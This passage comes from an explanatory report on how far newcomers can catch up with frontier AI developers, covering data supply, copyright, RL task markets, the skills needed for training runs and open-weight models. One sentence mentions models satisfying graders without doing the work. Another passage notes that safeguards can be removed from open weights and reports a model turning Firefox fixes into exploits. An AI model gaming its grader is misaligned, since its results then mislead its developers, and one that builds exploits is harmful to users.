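| 20 | 18 trillion | 58 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 60 | 32 trillion | 100 trillion | 316 trillion |
| 673 | 106 trillion | 335 trillion | 1,060 trillion |

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, estimated the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would exhaust it before 2026. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, raised the estimate to 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. In the meantime, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which increased the supply fivefold. They had also found that developers could reuse text, which multiplied the supply by another two to five. Because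 the 300 trillion includes this reuse, it corresponds to perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

The 2024 forecast gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would use up this supply between 2026 and 2032. The date depended on how much text they used per parameter. At five times the DeepMind ratio they would run out by 2027, and at 100 times by 2025.

The most pessimistic version of the forecast has not come true, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The largest training sets that developers have disclosed contain 30 to 40 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the estimated supply. Stanford's 2026 AI Index still cited a range of 2026 to 2032 for when the supply would run out, according to The Living Library, a website that follows research on public policy. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) said in November that high-quality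 text, not compute, already limits pretraining. High-quality text could already be scarce before the total supply runs out if only a small part of the web is good enough for training.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the compute spent on pretraining has grown about fourfold a year. If the ratio of training tokens to model parameters stays fixed, four times the compute takes twice the text. At that pace, a developer that used 33 trillion tokens in 2026 would need about 300 trillion in 2029. The actual pace may be slower, since most of Anthropic's recent models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

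The limit on text affects the leading developers before it affects those catching up. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, comes with an openly licensed pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. That is enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run at 20 tokens per parameter without repeating any data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) took token counts for its sources from public dataset pages on the website Hugging Face and set how many times to use each source. *Motif 3* (2026), a Korean-focused model, used 12.5 trillion tokens.

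### Training when text is scarce

A developer that runs short of text can use it more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measure the value of a repeated token as:

η = (E − U) ÷ (D − U)

U is the number of distinct tokens, D is the number of training tokens including repeats, and E is the amount of fresh text that would have produced the same error. A value of 1 means repeats are as good as fresh text, and 0 means they add nothing.

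In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens, η, fell to a half after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. With η at a half, five passes through a collection of U tokens are worth 3U fresh tokens (U + ½ × 4U). Six trillion tokens could then replace the 18 trillion that a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs, but five passes would mean training on 30 trillion tokens, which takes two-thirds more compute. The main experiments used models with at most 361 million parameters, so applying their results to a run of this size is a long extrapolation.

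Too much repetition makes a model worse because it starts to memorise its training text. When Chai and Xiong kept the training text fixed, the best number of epochs, or passes through the text, fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also found that each extra epoch did more damage than the last and that repetition harmed larger models more. A developer therefore cannot keep scaling up a model on the same text, at least with ordinary training methods.

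Kim and colleagues looked for better training methods for a developer with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens. They increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result, even with unlimited compute. Averaging many models would be expensive for users, but a single model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

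Nobody knows how much of that saving would remain at 18 trillion tokens, 90,000 times as much text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) improved on these methods but also found that the best result can require so many sequential training steps that a developer with a deadline could not finish them.

Huang and colleagues instead changed the model so that its final internal state for each token feeds into its processing of the next. This let a model of a given size do as well with up to 47 per cent less distinct text. But a larger ordinary model trained with the same compute did slightly better, so the method mainly helps developers that want to keep the model small.

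All of these methods use extra compute to make up for missing text, which suits companies that have plenty of chips.

### Licensed text and copyright

Newspapers, publishers and online forums sell access to text that developers cannot freely copy. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay the forum Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Reddit also sold access to OpenAI, so a deal with one developer does not necessarily exclude others. But a newcomer that signed several deals of this size could spend more on text than on its final training run.

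Private messages and company records are harder to buy. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to use private messages on a large scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies hold them. Developers with many users have private data of their own. The coding company Cursor, for example, can turn its customers' work into training tasks.

Public web pages are often free to read, but developers may not have the right to copy them. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026), published on the OECD's AI policy website, describes numerous lawsuits over such copying and a growing use of technical barriers to automated copying. A developer that starts collecting pages today may therefore find more of the web closed than earlier developers did, although it can still download older public archives such as Common Crawl.

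Anthropic has the largest known copyright bill. It had downloaded millions of pirated books, and a group of authors sued. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

That sum is 6 to 12 times the cost of the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example, and about 15 per cent of Anthropic's total expenses in 2025. It would have bankrupted most start-ups. The books were also a small part of the training data a large model needs. At 100,000 tokens each, 500,000 books hold 50 billion, less than 0.3 per cent of 18 trillion tokens.

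However, Anthropic was paying for piracy. It had also bought and scanned millions of printed books, which the judge allowed and which is much cheaper. At $20 a copy, 500,000 books would cost $10 million plus scanning. A newcomer that buys and scans books takes a far smaller legal risk than Anthropic did, but other courts may disagree about fair use. Using open datasets doesn't remove the risk either. Books3, one of the pirated collections that Anthropic downloaded, had been part of a popular open dataset called the Pile.

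### Expert-written examples and checkable tasks

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI. The interviewees worked at leading AI companies, newer developers, and suppliers of expert examples and reinforcement learning tasks. In reinforcement learning, an environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task consists of an instruction, such as building a table of revenue by region, and a grader that checks the result. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks.

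Suppliers such as Surge, Mercor and Turing recruit experts to write both examples and tasks, and they sell to any developer that can pay. Barber and Denain collected these prices for tasks and environments:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Six or seven figures a quarter |
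| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Most of the difficulty lies in the quality of the tasks. A model may find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the work, for example by looking up a later version of the program in which someone has already fixed the bug. The task must also suit the model's ability, because a model learns nothing from a task if its attempts all fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, a model that makes 64 attempts has a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A newcomer's weaker model might never succeed at the leaders' hardest tasks, so the newcomer has to start with easier ones.

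Total spending on training data is uncertain but large. Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and Epoch AI wrote in early 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data, including environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. At the usual price per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks.

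Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gave a much lower estimate. It put Anthropic's spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The estimate leaves out environments that Anthropic builds itself, and the $1 billion figure is for planned rather than actual spending. Even $1 billion is small next to spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026.

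Free tasks are most plentiful in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Prime Intellect runs a public hub of environments and pays contributors to add more, including some based on well-known benchmarks and textbook questions. The K2-Horizon team released software for generating tasks in areas such as search, tool use and software engineering. Outsiders cannot compare these collections with the leading companies' tasks, which are secret. The biggest gap is probably in office work, because good copies of commercial software are expensive and, according to one researcher, many existing copies are too buggy to be useful.

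A newcomer can also avoid part of this expense by training on examples of successful work. One supplier told Barber and Denain that developers who trail the frontier tend to prefer this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data, including rewritten web pages and records of a model completing tasks, has quickly become a major part of pretraining. Meta used no text from other models to pretrain Llama 3.1 in 2024, whereas synthetic text makes up nearly half of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large system for generating examples of tool use, followed by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments.

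At two FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 3 billion active parameters would need about 6 × 10²² FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens. This would cost $70,000–140,000 at the efficiency and prices assumed for training. A model with 450 billion active parameters would need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $11–22 million. Actual costs would be several times higher, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training models, and developers discard much of the output. Anyone can run an open-weight model or download text that others have generated. Using a leading company's model may produce better data but can break the company's terms of service.

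It is less clear how far synthetic text can replace human writing. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues found that it brought reliable gains only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. According to The Living Library, the 2026 AI Index still concluded that synthetic data had not proved to be a full substitute in pretraining. K2-Horizon is evidence that a capable model can learn from a large amount of synthetic text. Its largest version ranked first or second among five open-weight models on most tests of programming and computer tasks, but it lagged on expert-level science. The comparison cannot show whether synthetic data caused that weakness.

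### Whether data keeps newcomers out

A newcomer planning a 10²⁶ FLOP run can get enough text for free. Buying 20,000 tasks as well would cost $4–40 million. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during training, which would add $48 million. These sums are small compared with the $0.5–2 billion that the newcomer might spend on compute for experiments and the final run. Data therefore makes it more expensive to reproduce last year's best model, but does not prevent a well-funded developer from doing so.

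Matching today's best model is harder because part of the leaders' data is not for sale. Companies increasingly build training tasks themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. They also learn from their users and work with the owners of commercial software. Anthropic has partnered with the biology software company Benchling, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe. Other owners refuse access. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. A newcomer without customers or partners would have to pay to imitate this data, and the imitation would probably be worse.

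Even the leading developers face a data problem in building the first superintelligence, because human experts can't write examples of work that no human can do, and they may be unable to judge it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems would still have some real-world tasks to test themselves on and improve. This is most plausible where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with mathematical proofs and computer programs. In medicine or business strategy, where results may take years, a developer could need access to hospitals and companies as well as chips.

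## Skilled people and unwritten know-how

A developer that has chips, data and published methods still has to make them work together for months without an expensive mistake. Engineers can learn some of the necessary skill from public software and manuals, but they learn much of it by training one large model after another. Companies rarely describe their failures in detail. The most useful accounts are Meta's logbook for its 2022 model OPT-175B, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), and a recorded discussion from April 2025 among OpenAI staff about how they trained GPT-4.5.

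### What goes wrong in a large training run

Large clusters break down often. Meta trained OPT-175B, an open imitation of GPT-3, on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. The computation needed only about 34 days at the speed the chips reached, so the run lost roughly two-fifths of its time.

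By 2024 Meta had automated most of this work. Its training run for Llama 3.1 405B, on 16,000 H100s, had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, and software handled 99 per cent of them. At the same failure rate per chip, a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 33,000 H100s would stop about 1,600 times in 100 days. That would add 11 days to the run if each stop delayed it by ten minutes, and more than two months if each delayed it by an hour.

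Training can also become unstable even when all the chips are working: the model's error suddenly jumps and may keep rising. When this happened, Meta's OPT team usually went back to an earlier copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The team also tried a different optimisation procedure, but switched back when progress stalled. It had copied most of its settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, partly to avoid such problems. The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 14 tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples, but lagged behind when examples were included.

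Some bugs do damage without stopping the run. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes one that Hugging Face found while training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The team had split each layer across several chips, which all used the same random seed when each should have started with different random numbers. The training error looked normal. The team noticed the problem only because it had test scores from half-trained versions of its previous model, and the new model was doing no better despite being almost twice as large.

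By then, SmolLM3 had trained on 1 trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens, and the team had to start again. The lost computation would cost about $22,000–43,000 at the rental prices used earlier. Losing the same share of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost $11–22 million.

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4.5. Its engineers saw several apparently unrelated faults and voted on the likely cause. The correct answer got the fewest votes, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-written notes on the discussion. The cause was a bug in the sum function of PyTorch, a public software library that most AI developers use. The bug crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps, so it would have been easy to ignore, but fixing it made all the other faults disappear.

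Developers also make mistakes with data. Hugging Face warns that scientific papers, which seem like ideal training material, can make small models worse because the writing is so specialised. During SmolLM3's later training, a bug in the team's software deleted every system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the data. The team found the bug by chatting with the model, because it had not shown up in the test scores.

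The most expensive mistake is to bet on the wrong approach. GPT-4.5 took about two years of work and, at times, almost all of OpenAI's effort. Six months after it came out, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was stronger and probably took less compute to train.

### Why papers teach little of this

Technical reports mostly describe the choices that worked. Hugging Face writes that these reports leave out the late-night debugging and apply "a bit of rosy retrospection". A reader may learn which learning rate a team used but not why the team lowered it halfway through the run.

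Many problems are also specific to one cluster or generation of chips. OpenAI's staff said that failure rates are high when hardware is new, then fall as engineers learn how it behaves. A description of older chips is therefore of limited help to a company that has just bought the latest ones.

Engineers also have to judge which warning signs matter. One member of the GPT-4.5 team compared interpreting the noisy measurements to "reading tea leaves", and another estimated that about half of the alarming signs turned out to be harmless. If engineers stop the run too often, thousands of chips sit idle, but if they carry on, they may spend weeks training a damaged model. OpenAI usually starts a large run with known problems unsolved, because fixing them all first would take too long.

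Hugging Face thinks teams learn this judgement through practice, and that a team training a new model every quarter will improve much faster than one training a new model every year. A newcomer can afford some practice, because a complete run the size of SmolLM3's takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which costs $240,000–480,000 at the earlier prices. But some faults appear only on tens of thousands of chips, and few people have worked with that many.

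### How much easier it is to repeat a success

During the GPT-4.5 discussion, Altman asked how small a team from OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with everything the company now knew. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* also reports that a far smaller team could retrain GPT-4 using OpenAI's newer systems.

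Daniel Selsam, another researcher on the project, said that knowing someone else has done something is "a huge cheat code" that makes it immensely easier to do, because the hard part is having the conviction to try.

Paino's team would have OpenAI's software, data and chips, which hundreds of colleagues had spent years developing, so his estimate does not mean that any ten good engineers could build GPT-4. But people outside OpenAI have made similar estimates. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. Dozens of contributors spent a year building its first large model, BLOOM.

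Some evidence from other projects also suggests that knowing a goal is achievable helps people reach it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after one athlete showed it was possible.

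Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times as many resources as repeating well-documented work. The estimate draws on Tülu 3, a project at the research institute Ai2 to improve Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models through post-training. More than 20 people worked on it for four to five months in 2024, used 100 to 600 chips at a time and evaluated about 1,000 versions of the models. Two to four engineers could apply the same methods now that Ai2 has published them.

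All these estimates are for reproducing something that already exists, so they can't be used to estimate how many people it would take to build the first superintelligence.

### Whether money can buy the skill

Meta and xAI spent billions of dollars to reach the frontier quickly. Meta already had plenty of chips and experienced staff when it began, while xAI was a new company.

| | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
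| Start | June 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed | March 2023 |
| Money | $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, plus record pay packages | About $12 billion raised by the end of 2024 |
| Chips | Equivalent to about 1 million H100s at the end of 2025 | 100,000 H100s by September 2024 |
| First model near the frontier | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Grok 3, February 2025 |
| Time taken | 10 months | 23 months |

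**Meta.** Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a clear failure for a company with so much compute. Meta also damaged its credibility by publishing benchmark scores from unreleased, specialised versions of the model, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. In June, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new research unit. Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then offered researchers at rival companies pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

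The new team rebuilt Meta's methods and software over nine months. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), and only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. The two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13. The comparison exaggerates how much Meta's new staff achieved, because Muse Spark was the company's first reasoning model and OpenAI had shown in 2024 how much reasoning helped. Muse Spark was also weaker on practical work, scoring 1,427 on a test of professional tasks, while GPT-5.4 scored 1,676.

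Meta said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Catch-up progress of 6- to 16-fold a year would produce a similar saving in the time between the two releases. The rebuild therefore seems to have brought Meta level with other developers on efficiency, but there is no sign that it moved ahead of them.

The result suggests that a company with enough chips can, in less than a year, buy most of the skill it lacks. But Meta changed its management, methods and data at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new researchers. The Scale AI deal alone cost 60 to 120 times as much as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, though Meta got a stake in Scale AI as well as its chief executive.

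Meta's models have continued to improve. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 the updated Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a coding benchmark. On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, both trained at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Zuckerberg said these models had reached the frontier. The testing company Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other benchmarks, according to *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026).

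The October models show the effect of compute as well as talent. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the new models handle unfamiliar tasks better because they build on larger, stronger pretrained models. Meta planned to spend $145 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Meta's published comparisons included GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

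Elon Musk founded xAI with 11 researchers, several of whom had worked at DeepMind, Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. The company released its first model in November 2023 and built the Colossus data centre in 2024. Grok 3 was among the best models available in February 2025. Five months later, Grok 4 scored 73 on an index of benchmarks, while the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 70.

xAI therefore went from nothing to the top of a major ranking in 28 months. Its founders already had years of experience at leading companies, so this does not show that inexperienced people could do the same with enough money. Epoch AI also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. If so, a newcomer with fewer chips could not have matched them using the same methods.

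Staying at the frontier has been harder. Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, and in April Grok 4.20 scored below Muse Spark. The company is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. In July it released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with the coding company Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). The model has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor, and Musk said early tests put it close to Anthropic's Claude Opus or perhaps ahead (IANS, 2026, *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla*). Musk also planned to release a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year.

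A new flagship model, Grok 4.6, followed in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). But SpaceX also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Anthropic may have been able to use the chips better, although SpaceX may simply have wanted the income.

### Pay and movement between companies

Most AI researchers earn far less than the people Meta tried to hire. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

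Hiring 100 junior researchers at the American rate would cost a newcomer $35 million a year, far less than the $0.5–2 billion it might spend on compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP model and the experiments behind it. The newcomer would have more trouble finding a few people who have led large training runs and persuading them to leave companies that can match almost any offer. DeepSeek's success shows that a company can build a strong team without paying American salaries, but most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

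Researchers who change employers take know-how with them, including secrets short enough to remember. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral AI, but researchers also move from universities and smaller companies to the leading ones. Epoch AI therefore doubts that staff movement can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

### Why some large teams fail

Even a company with excellent researchers can fail to combine their work into one good model. Interconnects argues that the core training team should stay small as the company grows, because the people who choose the final design and data need to understand how the parts affect one another. Other groups can collect data, write tests or build software without being as closely involved.

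Large organisations often interfere with this process. Managers may insist on a method that experiments do not support, or delay a release until their own group's work is in it. Interconnects says that Google took the longest of the leading companies to solve such problems, and that Meta, at the time of writing, still seemed to be looking for a culture that made full use of its people and chips. Meta's recovery with Muse fits that diagnosis but does not prove it.

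Better management cannot replace compute either. Interconnects considers the number of chips the main limit on post-training projects, followed by the number of people willing to keep testing new data. It advises companies with fewer than 500 H100s against trying to build a leading model with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Whether newcomers can copy the leaders' organisations

Established companies also have internal software, records of failed experiments, tested procedures and close relationships with chip suppliers. Some people in the field think these assets make the leaders increasingly hard to catch, because a competitor cannot buy them and would need years to build its own.

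Anthropic's early history is evidence against this. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021 and took less than a year to build the systems they needed to train large models. Experienced people could evidently rebuild much of what they had left behind. EleutherAI, a group made up mostly of volunteers, trained a model with 20 billion parameters by early 2022, though Google's largest model that year had 540 billion.

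Public software and model designs also give newcomers some of the leaders' experience. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, used Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a training program with about 269,000 lines of code. It also started from the design of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face advises newcomers to start from a proven design, because other teams have already found and fixed many of its problems.

The leaders' advantage may still grow as training becomes more complicated. OpenAI needed more chips for GPT-4.5 than it had in any one cluster, so it trained across several. Its model designers and systems engineers began working closely together six to nine months before the run. A newcomer can hire people who have done this before, but they would still need time to build and test a system for its chips. AI systems that can write and debug training software could shorten that work for both leaders and newcomers.

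## What published research and open models pass on

A newcomer that cannot hire staff from the leading developers can still use what other developers release. This can include papers, code, datasets, the parameters of finished models (their weights), and occasionally everything needed to repeat the training.

| What a developer releases | What it saves a newcomer | What the newcomer still needs |
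|---|---|---|
| Paper | The search for a method that works | Code, data, compute and practice |
| Training code | Months of programming and debugging | Data, compute and settings that suit its own chips |
| Dataset | Collecting and filtering text | Compute and a way to train |
| Weights | The final training run and the experiments behind it | Chips to run the model |
| Full recipe | Most of the experiments for a model of that size | Compute for the run, and new experiments to go further |

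Many companies call a model "open source" when they have released only its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks for enough detail that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. A few public projects release everything. A Swiss consortium, for example, trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

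Licences differ too. According to Epoch AI's database, anyone may use Alibaba's Qwen3-235B without restriction, Moonshot limits some uses of Kimi K2, and Mistral released its Large 2 model for non-commercial use only.

### Olmo 3, a complete recipe

The research institute Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its training text, software, settings and copies of the model saved at many points during training. Ai2 trained the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters, on about 6 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computing would cost $1.3–2.6 million at the rental prices used for the final run.

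Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which is the same size, took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. But Ai2 trained Olmo 3 partly on the outputs of other models, and Olmo 3's total leaves out the compute that went into those. Epoch therefore treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what such training can achieve.

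The copies saved during training may be as useful to a newcomer as the finished model. Hugging Face found its SmolLM3 bug by comparing the run with partly trained versions of an earlier model, and a newcomer that follows Ai2's recipe can make the same check against partly trained versions of Olmo 3.

Repeating the recipe produces a good model of modest size. The run used about a ninetieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so building a much larger model would require new tests.

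### How quickly academics rebuilt AlphaFold 2

Developers have also rebuilt systems whose makers released very little. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2's results in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which did nearly the same thing.

The team had worked from an outline of AlphaFold 2. It knew that the model predicted a protein's shape directly from a set of related sequences, used attention (the central operation of the transformer), and treated a rotated molecule as the same molecule in its last stage. The team did not know the detailed design, or the error measures and techniques that DeepMind used in training.

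RoseTTAFold was clearly weaker than AlphaFold 2, scoring about 80 per cent against about 90 on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones. The academics trained it for four weeks on 64 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's total, but it appears to assume the slower of the V100's two modes for 16-bit arithmetic. The faster mode would give about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the academics may not have used less compute than AlphaFold 2 did.

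### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts those 130 days as the time DeepSeek took to catch up, because R1 matched the preview's score on an index of benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, used a different set of benchmarks and found R1 still 12 points behind. By their measure, DeepSeek closed the gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview.

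DeepSeek already had an important part of the method. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker gives each attempt a reward r, and each attempt then receives a score:

A = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

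Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then in a group of eight attempts with two correct, the correct ones score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Older methods usually needed a second large model to estimate the reward to expect from an attempt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute.

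Other companies may have followed even faster. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic had a working version long before it got the full benefit, because its capability scores did not begin to rise faster until late 2025. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so all these intervals understate its lead.

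### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

The cost that newspapers quoted most often for DeepSeek's success was $5.6 million. It comes from the company's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, for 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The figure is credible for what it covers. Training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which over that many chip-hours is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per chip-hour, nearly the same as in the worked example for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. DeepSeek later said the reinforcement learning and related work that turned V3 into R1 cost only $294,000.

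DeepSeek said in its report that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded staff, data and the purchase of the chips, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. DeepSeek has not published its spending on experiments. If its ratio of spending on other research compute to spending on final training matched that of MiniMax or Z.ai, V3's total compute cost would be about $25–45 million.

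R1 probably took less compute than o1. Epoch AI estimates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times its figure for R1, but calls the o1 estimate speculative. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with little extra compute.

### Downloading, improving and starting again

A company that wants a strong model can download one, improve a downloaded one or train its own. Downloading is by far the cheapest. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so anyone who downloads it avoids a final training run costing $7–14 million, as well as the experiments that led up to it.

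The largest open models are still expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone occupy 35 chips, which would cost $460,000–920,000 to rent for a year. Smaller models need far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

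The user also gets permanent control of the model and can remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch researchers used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Improving a model costs more, but R1 shows that a small extra expense can achieve a lot. Turning V3 into R1 cost about 5 per cent of what DeepSeek had already spent on V3's final training run. V3 scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142. Anyone with V3's weights, suitable problems and people who knew how to run reinforcement learning could have attempted the same step.

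The strength of an open model limits how much it can gain from further training, because a weak model learns little from the hardest tasks. A developer that wants to overtake the frontier will usually have to pretrain a stronger model, and an existing model's weights do not show what data it was trained on or which experiments failed during its development.

### What the leading companies no longer publish

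Google described the transformer in full in 2017. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it showed that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer, but it did not explain how it trained the model. It also hid most of o1's reasoning from users.

Even basic facts about leading closed models, such as how much compute was used to train them, are now missing. Epoch AI's database has no training compute estimate for o3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, and Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. It has confident estimates for the open models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 were an exception, but they showed results rather than methods.

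Companies have also changed their minds about releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in 2026. Alibaba releases most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu moved toward releasing weights after DeepSeek released R1, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5. The open model scores 141 on Epoch's index, well below the 150 of GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time.

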